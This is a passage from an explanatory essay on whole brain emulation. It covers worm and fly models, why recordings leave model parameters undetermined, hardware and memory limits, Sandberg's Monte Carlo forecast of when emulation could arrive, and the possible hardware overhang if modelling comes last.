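BAAIWorm, a simulated worm that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, sends signals from brain to body and back. It simulates 136 neurons, each divided into many small compartments, with 14 types of ion channel and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. The team checked five of the neurons against patch-clamp recordings and gave the others parameters according to their functional group. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classifies BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital copy of the nervous system. Its synapses stay fixed, so it cannot learn.

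*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a newer model that predicts the worm's movements from recordings of its neurons. Each recording covers only some of the neurons, so the researchers assumed that each neuron's activity depends on what the worm is doing and, once that is known, not on the other neurons. This is a sensible way to predict movement, but it makes the model a simulation rather than an emulation, because it leaves out how neurons affect one another.

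Several groups want to collect the missing data systematically. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating the worm's neurons in turn to find out how each one converts its inputs into outputs. They expected to need thousands of hours of experiments and did not publish a budget. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* also proposes mapping the wiring and molecules of the same animals afterwards, so that researchers could learn which molecules produce which electrical behaviour. The tools for stimulating single neurons while recording many others already work in worms, so this plan mostly needs money, microscope time and coordination between laboratories.

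### Why recordings leave parameters open

It may seem that a long enough recording of a living brain would reveal every parameter. It often does not, because different sets of parameters can produce the same activity. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, with strengths *a* and *b*. If A and B fire at rates r_A and r_B,

input to C = a × r_A + b × r_B.

Now suppose that A and B always fire together, ten times a second, and that C's input is 100 units. Then *a* + *b* = 10. The strengths could be 4 and 6, or 9 and 1, or 13 and −3, in which case B inhibits C. A longer recording would only give the same equation again. But if an experimenter makes A fire alone at the same rate and C's input is 40 units, then *a* must be 4 and *b* 6.

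Many neurons in a freely moving worm seem to vary in activity together, which makes it hard to tell from recordings which ones affect which. Earlier work found that a few measures of the worm's behaviour can account for much of its neural activity. If so, recordings from 150 neurons contain far fewer than 150 independent signals. Existing recordings are also too slow to capture many electrical events, which last only milliseconds. One of the largest sets sampled about 150 neurons in the worm's head 1.7 times a second. Unrecorded neurons add to the ambiguity, since one of them may be driving two recorded neurons that appear to affect each other.

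### Automatic fitting

Modellers used to adjust parameters by hand until the simulated voltages looked right. Genetic algorithms later took over some of this work, selecting the sets of values that best matched the recordings. Some newer simulators calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. If the error is

L = Σ (recorded − simulated)²,

the program repeatedly replaces each parameter *p* with

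p − η × dL/dp,

where η is a small step size. Engineers train artificial neural networks in the same way.

This matters to the argument about software because one short routine can set five parameters or five million. Much of what looks like hand-written detail in an older model can be calculated instead. The article in Asterisk suggests also using symbolic regression, which searches for equations as well as the numbers in them. If it works on neurons, programmers might not have to write separate rules for each kind of cell.

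Automatic fitting cannot identify the right answer when several fit the data equally well. Given the recordings of A, B and C firing together, the program would return one possible answer without indicating that there were others. BAAIWorm's designers let their fitting program choose the properties of synapses without strictly enforcing what is known about each neuron's transmitter. Some synapses in the model may therefore excite cells that the real synapses inhibit.

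A model that leaves out known biology needs far more data. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held for about 20 time steps. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that extending them to 180 steps would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Including known wiring and ion channel equations reduces the amount of data needed by ruling out most possible models in advance.

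### Finding out why a model is wrong

If an emulated worm turns left where the real one turns right, the cause could be a bug in the simulation engine, errors in the model data, or equations that leave out something real neurons do.

Bugs are the easiest problems to isolate. The team can run the same equations and data on a second simulation engine written by other people, and any sizeable difference must come from the code or the method of calculation. They can also shorten the time step to see whether the results change. The Izhikevich model, a popular set of equations for spiking neurons, can behave differently at different step sizes, and someone who did not check might mistake that difference for a property of the neuron.

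The team can look for bad data by checking the tracing around the neurons involved against the images. Comparing the model with a living animal is less conclusive, because the animal they recorded is usually not the one they scanned. Many connections vary between worms, so a mismatch may reflect a real difference between the two animals.

Biology missing from the model is harder to find because neither the code nor the scan shows a gap. Automatic fitting can also hide the omission. If a model lacks a neuropeptide, the fitting program may strengthen some synapses to compensate, and the error will appear only in situations the recordings did not cover.

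Software engineers test the parts of a program before they test the whole. OpenWorm uses the tool SciUnit in a similar way, to compare its model with experiments at several scales. For larval zebrafish, the ZAPBench benchmark gives a model 10 seconds of recorded neural activity and scores its predictions of the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. A model could score well even if its mechanism is wrong.

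The Transmitter suggests a stricter test, in which researchers would remove an ion channel from the model, use gene editing to remove it from living worms, and compare the results. Nobody would have adjusted the model to match the edited worms, so a correct prediction would be good evidence that its mechanism is right. Experimenters can repeat such tests thousands of times on worms and flies. They could not do the same to a person, so a human emulation would have to rely on rules that had passed these tests in other animals and in human tissue.

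### Brittle programs and tolerant brains

Lanier's complaint that software breaks before it bends applies to the engine and the translation programs. Errors in the model data can be far less serious, because a neuron usually responds to many synapses at once. In the fly model, a single burst of input has to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a neuron fire. If the strength of each synapse is off by a random 30% or so, the error in their total is only about

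30% ÷ √160 ≈ 2.4%.

Errors cancel like this only if they are independent. A bug that makes every synapse 30% too strong leaves the total 30% too strong, and one split error can remove a whole branch with hundreds of synapses. An emulation could therefore tolerate many small measurement errors and still fail because of one bug.

The fast signalling in living brains seems to be robust. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online memo from 2026, points out that patients who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But part of their recovery may come from rewiring, which a model with fixed synapses cannot do.

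The memo argues that the rules by which synapses change over hours and days are more delicate. Lack of sleep and common sedatives impair the formation of memories, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. Small errors in these rules can also build up. Suppose a faulty rule made a synapse 0.1% stronger every hour and nothing corrected it. After a year its strength would have grown by a factor of

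1.001⁸⁷⁶⁰ ≈ 6,300.

Modellers add stabilising terms to prevent runaway growth. The emulation might then stay stable but gradually come to learn and feel differently from the person it was copied from.

Researchers cannot watch synapses change in an intact brain, because the methods that show them in enough detail destroy the tissue. They could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and examine them at different times afterwards. By the memo's rough estimate, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. The memo does not include an estimate of how many measurements researchers would need to work out the rules for how synapses change. According to the memo, most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, so much of this work might need doing only once.

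## Forecasts of whether hardware, scanning or modelling comes last

Brain emulation requires sufficiently powerful computers, a scan of a whole brain, and the measurements, rules and software to turn the scan into a working model. A forecast has to estimate a date for each and take the latest. Most forecasts start with computers because only computers have a long price record to extrapolate from.

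### The price of enough computing power

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much memory and processing power each level of emulation needs, and when $1 million would buy enough processing power. They based the dates on how fast processing power per dollar had been growing, which was tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. The last column of the table compares their dates with El Capitan, an American supercomputer.

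| Level | Memory (petabytes) | Operations per second | Date on the ordinary-computer trend | Date on the supercomputer trend | Date from El Capitan's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neurons | 8 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2041 |
| 5, electrical state of the membrane | 10 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2067 |
| 6, chemical concentrations | 1,000 | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2086 |
| 7, proteins | 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 | 2093 |
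| 8, states of protein complexes | 100,000 | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 | 2099 |
| 10, single molecules | 310 billion | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 | 2204 |

The check compares two machines. Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost about $100 million, which is 10 million operations a second per dollar. Zanichelli and colleagues put El Capitan at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and the typical cost of a present-day supercomputer at $600 million, or about 2.9 billion per dollar. That is a 283-fold gain between 2008 and 2024, so a tenfold gain took

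16 ÷ log₁₀(283) ≈ 6.5 years.

The cautious trend has therefore held almost exactly, but the optimistic one has not. The optimistic dates also seem to contain an error, because they start from Roadrunner's speed as if the machine had cost $1 million. Correcting this with the roadmap's price formula makes the dates about seven years later, which moves level 4 from 2019 to 2026. But at El Capitan's price, $1 million buys only about 0.3% of the processing power that level 4 needs.

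A budget of $1 billion brings the cautious dates forward by 19 years. El Capitan already exceeds the level 4 figure, and level 5 would follow in the late 2040s. AI companies own machines that look even more powerful. Zanichelli and colleagues credit a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, built by the AI company xAI, with a theoretical 10²⁰ operations a second. The chips reach that speed only at low precision and on the dense matrix arithmetic used to train neural networks, so a brain simulation would achieve far fewer operations a second.

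These dates assume that progress continues, but in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw two threats to it, heat and better software. According to a study they cite, heat would limit machines built with known methods to between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations a second, fewer than level 5 requires. They also suspected that the bloated programs Lanier complained about help sell new hardware, and that leaner programs would weaken the demand that pays for faster chips.

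### Why memory became the limit

Memory looked like an easy requirement to meet in 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom forecast that $1 million would buy the eight petabytes needed for level 4 by 2019. The El Capitan supercomputer has about nine terabytes per $1 million of its price, roughly 900 times less. The comparison is harsh, because El Capitan uses expensive, very fast memory and its price includes the processors. But slow memory would be little use to a simulation that has to read it constantly.

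Memory has also grown far more slowly than processing power. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that El Capitan has 42,400 times the Earth Simulator's processing power but only 540 times its memory. They conclude that the main hardware limits for mammal-sized brains are now memory capacity and the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips.

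The reason lies in what a simulation does with a synapse. The processor fetches a stored weight, adds it to a neuron's input and moves on, so it does very little arithmetic for each byte it reads. Take the one-petabyte list of connections worked out earlier, with 10¹⁴ connections at ten bytes each. A simple program goes through the whole list at every time step, typically 10,000 times per simulated second:

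10¹⁵ bytes × 10⁴ steps = 10¹⁹ bytes per second.

An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so keeping pace with a living brain would take three million of them. An event-driven program reads a connection only when the sending neuron fires. If neurons fire once a second on average, it reads 10¹⁵ bytes a second, and 300 chips are fast enough. But each chip holds only 80 billion bytes, so storing the list of connections takes 12,500 chips, and most of their processing power would go unused.

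The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a similar figure of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s per emulation, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run.

The interconnect causes a different delay. The Chinese simulation of 86 billion neurons in 2024 ran 120 times slower than a living brain, which Asimov Press attributes mainly to processors waiting for messages from one another. Faster chips would not help much, and the gap between processing speed and bandwidth is widening. According to Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold.

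Better programs can make up for some of this missing hardware. Event-driven code can cut the computing needed by a factor of a hundred or more, though the gain shrinks when many neurons fire at once. Models that follow the membrane voltage continuously, such as Hodgkin and Huxley's, are also hard to convert to event-driven code. Few of the simulators that run on graphics chips support it, and neuroscientists have only recently begun to use these chips on a large scale.

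Whether memory is the limit depends on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues' more demanding scenario divides each neuron into five compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 has 10¹⁵ compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron. El Capitan has about half the memory that level 5 needs but less than a five-thousandth of the processing power, so processing would still be by far the tighter limit at that level.

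Scanning a human brain in one year would produce about 600 terabits of data a second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They do not regard bandwidth as a fundamental obstacle, because Google has demonstrated more than 20 times that capacity inside a data centre and compression could reduce the flow over a hundredfold.

### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

A forecast for emulation as a whole has to combine hardware with factors that have no price record. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) combines them by random sampling. His program drew a value for each uncertain quantity, calculated when emulation would arrive with those values, and repeated this 100,000 times.

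| Quantity | How the program chose it |
|---|---|
| Level of emulation | Around level 5, with a standard deviation of one level |
| Money for the computer | $1 million to $1 billion, with every tenfold step equally likely |
| Processing power per dollar | S-shaped curves fitted to random samples of past data, so that growth eventually levels off |
| Start of serious work on scanning | Some time in the 30 years after 2014 |
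| Time to develop scanning | About 10 years from that start, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time to develop the neuroscience | Counted from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

Whatever comes last sets the date:

arrival = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date).

Suppose the program draws level 5, a budget of $100 million and a price curve that makes a powerful enough computer affordable in 2055. Counting from the start of serious scanning work in 2030, scanning takes 12 years and is ready in 2042, while the neuroscience takes 35 years and is ready in 2065. Neuroscience comes last, so emulation arrives in 2065, ten years after the hardware is available.

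Sandberg ran the model with two historical records of computer prices, one from Koh and Magee and one from the economist William Nordhaus. He also tried a version with no levelling off.

| | Koh and Magee's prices | Nordhaus's prices | No levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
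| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | Less often |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Less often |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | Never happens |

The arrival dates cover only the scenarios in which emulation succeeds. The version without any levelling off gives the latest dates because its single exponential curve also has to fit the slow progress of earlier decades, so it misses the faster growth after 2000.

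Using a different price record changes the most likely bottleneck from hardware to neuroscience, so the model gives little support to either answer. The price curves are also extremely uncertain, with the top of the 90% range for processing power per dollar in 2100 more than 10³⁷ times the bottom.

Newer prices narrow this a little. The logarithmic midpoint of Sandberg's budget range is about $32 million. If the trend from Roadrunner to El Capitan continues, that sum will buy a level 4 machine in about 2031, a level 5 machine in 2057 and a level 6 machine in 2076. The hardware date thus moves by about 19 to 26 years per level, and only experiments on neurons can show which level is necessary.

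The share for scanning is probably too low. Sandberg assumed that scanning technology would take about as long as the Human Genome Project, and he set no budget for it. The 2026 memo estimates that imaging a human brain with electron microscopes would take roughly 190,000 machine-years and cost about $100 billion, a hundred times the largest computer budget in the model. Expansion microscopy, the tissue-swelling method that E11 Bio uses, might cut this to 16,000 machine-years and $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined the fastest microscopes with the necessary tissue preparation.

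The costs also exclude energy. In most of Sandberg's scenarios the first emulation uses far more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the world's electricity production.

### Where the model puts software

Sandberg's model has no separate variable for writing the software. Its neuroscience variable covers everything needed to turn a scan into a running model, including computer vision algorithms, experiments and methods of validation. A scenario in which the last task is finishing a tracing program therefore falls under neuroscience, as does one in which biologists are still measuring ion channels. The model also has no separate date for the simulation engine.

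The 35% and 51% in the table are therefore upper limits on how often software comes last in the model. If the measurements took longer than the programming in nine out of ten of those scenarios, software would come last in only about 4% or 5% of all successful scenarios. Nine out of ten is an illustrative assumption, and the model provides no basis for choosing a better number.

The spread of 30 years is also a guess, and Sandberg called this the hardest part to estimate. A forecaster would normally look at how long similar projects took, but nobody will know which projects are similar until researchers have learned what kind of problem it is. By then the forecast would be too late to be useful. He acknowledged that the model mostly combines his own prior guesses, and said it is useful because it lets people change the assumptions and see how the results change.

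### Hidden bottlenecks

In *Will We Hit a Wall?* (*Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013), Jeff Alstott argued that emulation depends on a network of technologies and that most forecasts cover only a few of them. A slowly developing technology that forecasters overlooked could delay all the rest. He thought a detailed map of the network would help to find such bottlenecks early so that researchers could work on them, even if the forecast for each technology was rough.

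The rule that the last technology sets the date makes omissions costly. Suppose three technologies each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2060, independently of one another. The chance that all three are ready is

0.5³ = 12.5%.

If ten necessary technologies each have an independent 50% chance of being ready by a given date, the chance that all ten are ready is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The real chance is higher because the technologies are not independent. Better scans speed up neuroscience, and cheaper chips help with everything. Still, leaving a necessary technology out of a forecast can only make the predicted date too early.

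Recent work suggests several candidates for Alstott's hidden bottleneck. Estimates of computing needs usually cover running an emulation but not fitting its parameters to recordings beforehand. Zanichelli and colleagues left fitting out because they found no reliable figures, although they think it could take a lot of computing. By the memo's estimate, imaging a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 fairly simple microscopes, and the supply of components would be the constraint. Experiments on neurons grown in a dish also have to wait one to three months for the cells to mature.

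Software could also contain such a bottleneck. A forecaster who lists "image processing" as one item may miss a stage within it, such as estimating a cell's electrical properties from its appearance, that takes longer than all the others together.

### Dates that forecasters have given

Early forecasts of detailed brain models have a poor record. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project, promised in a 2009 lecture that a computer would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project ended without simulating one.

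Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that detailed models of the brain's regions would exist within 30 years, by 2031. Asimov Press reported in 2026 that even for the mouse, scientists had models only of particular brain regions, such as one with 50,000 neurons from the visual cortex.

Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy the power of a human brain by 2020 failed. Sandberg and Bostrom list his estimate of that power as 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which costs about $7 million at El Capitan's price. Consumer graphics cards may be 20 times cheaper for the same number of less precise operations, but that would still cost about $350,000. The example fits poorly with the argument that software lags behind hardware, because the hardware was late as well.

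Forecasters can also be too cautious. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) revisited essays from 2014 in which leading neuroscientists imagined the future of their field. He concluded that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology. He also found that naming a worthwhile capability had often been useful, even when the method first proposed for it failed.

Max Schons, who co-led the 2025 report, wrote in Asimov Press that an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could exist within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s, costing about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, costing tens of billions. He says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay a human emulation until the end of the century.

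Schons estimates that the first step would cost around $100 million, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts it in the low hundreds of millions. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from many people's data and lacking any one person's memories, and an emulation of a particular person to come later.

Opinion about the bottleneck has shifted since the roadmap. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and money for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back. Schons now ranks the data needed to set the neurons' parameters first. A team led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick reached the same conclusion in a 2026 review, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. The team proposes judging a brain model by how much measurement constrains it rather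 than by how many neurons a computer can run. The review discusses digital twins, which scientists would keep updating from a living person's brain. That is harder than an emulation from a single scan, so the review somewhat overstates the measurement problem for emulation.

### If advanced AI comes first

All these dates could change if AI systems start doing the research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the most definite forecast. It predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It concludes that AGI will almost certainly arrive before human brain emulation, which would take decades without AGI.

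The memo then discusses how fast AGI could complete brain emulation. Tracing and proofreading would become practically free, and AI would design the experiments, so the remaining delays would be physical.

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Growing neurons and measuring how they respond and change | 3–12 |
| Scanning a mouse, emulating it and checking its behaviour | 2–4 |
| Preparing and scanning a human brain | 2–4 |
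| Total, if each step has to wait for the one before | 7–20 |

The memo predicts that it will take longer in practice, perhaps several years. If a mouse emulation failed, the team would have to do another round of measurements. Scanning also destroys the brain, so if the team later found that the scan had missed an important protein, they could not rescan the same brain.

Schons is more sceptical about how much AI would speed up the work. He expects large gains in some areas but doubts that they will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps that involve handling tissue. Brooks's formula for programming also applies here. If physical work takes 40% of the project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes at most 2.5 times as fast (1/0.4).

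The two forecasts differ mainly on how quickly machines and robots could do the laboratory work. Under both, software is unlikely to come last. AI automates computer-based tasks first, and by late 2026 it had cut the cost of some large programs several hundredfold. If AI stayed good at programming but poor at laboratory science, software would be even less likely to be the bottleneck.

Brain research might itself bring advanced AI sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would learn to reproduce parts or aspects of the human brain well before they could emulate a whole one. If AI developers could use those partial models, progress towards emulation would make it more likely that advanced AI arrives first. How likely this is depends on whether the partial models are useful on their own, and AI has so far advanced mostly without copying brains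 in detail.

AGI could also remove the economic reason to finish developing brain emulation. The memo estimates that an emulation would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as a person for the same amount of thinking, and far more than an AI system. Sponsors who wanted cheap mental work would then have no use for emulation, so when it arrived would depend on people who valued it for science, medicine or survival.

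### Warning time

If hardware comes last, society will have warning of a human emulation because animals will be emulated first. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated how many years before a human each animal could be emulated for the same money, assuming that computing needs grow with the number of synapses.

| Animal | Synapses compared with a human | Years before a human, cautious trend | Years before a human, optimistic trend |
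|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | 14% | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Cat | 3% | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Rat | 0.26% | 16 | 9.6 |
| Mouse | 0.1% | 19 | 11 |

A working mouse emulation would be hard to ignore, and on the cautious trend governments would have almost two decades to respond to it.

If scanning comes last, the computers and models will be ready before there are brain scans to use with them. Scans would be scarce and expensive at first, but copying a finished emulation would be cheap, so Sandberg expected a few people's brains to serve as templates for many emulations.

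If modelling comes last, a breakthrough could follow a long period in which the field seemed to make no progress and few people paid attention to it.

### How large an overhang could be

Late modelling could also leave a hardware overhang of spare computing power. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg discussed the general case of AI of human ability in their 2010 paper *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. Some forecasters expected such AI to follow soon after cheap enough hardware. Shulman and Sandberg argued that if the software took much longer, the eventual change would be more abrupt, because the first successful program would run on cheap, plentiful machines. Its owners could soon run many copies or run them very fast.

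The same reasoning applies to an emulation delayed by its software or by the neuroscience. Suppose level 4 turns out to be detailed enough. On the trend from Roadrunner to El Capitan, $1 million buys the processing power for one emulation in about 2041. If the modelling is not ready until 2061, processing per dollar has had another 20 years to grow:

10^(20/6.5) ≈ 1,200.

The first team could then run 1,200 emulations for $1 million, or 1.2 million for $1 billion. In comparison, $1 million would have run one emulation if the modelling had been ready in 2041.

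The overhang would be much smaller for an emulation that depended mainly on moving data, because memory and interconnects improve slowly. If chips cost the same in 2061 as in 2041 and improve at the rates that Zanichelli and colleagues report, memory bandwidth would grow by a factor of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, over those 20 years, and interconnect bandwidth by 1.4¹⁰, or about 29. The overhang would then be a factor of dozens rather than thousands.

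Owners would also find it easier to make copies than to speed up a single emulation, because the parts of one brain must constantly exchange signals and separate copies need not. At 1,000 times normal speed, a signal that normally takes one millisecond to pass between two neurons must arrive within a microsecond. Light travels 300 metres in that time, and messages through a real network travel much more slowly. The memo puts the practical limit for an early emulation at about five times the speed of a living brain.

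Sandberg's model produces far larger overhangs. In half of the scenarios where scanning or neuroscience came last, $1 million bought enough computing power for fewer than 1,000 emulations. But in a quarter of them the figure reached several billion, and in a tenth it reached 10¹⁶. Those extremes combine an unexpectedly simple brain, a late breakthrough and decades of very fast growth in computing. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them. When hardware came last, $1 million bought enough for at most one emulation, and sometimes for only a thousandth of one.

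The memo's figures imply that a small hardware overhang already exists. The xAI cluster of 100,000 H100s could run between two and ten of the emulations the memo describes, if anyone had the scan and the rules needed to build one. Each would cost at least $20,000 an hour, so they would have little effect on the economy. The overhang would become important only if chips kept getting cheaper for many more years while scanning and modelling remained unfinished.

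People following the field could see a late breakthrough in modelling coming as models of worms, flies and mice improve, but they might have little notice. In the memo's schedule for a world with AGI, a successful mouse emulation comes only two to four months before the human scan is finished.
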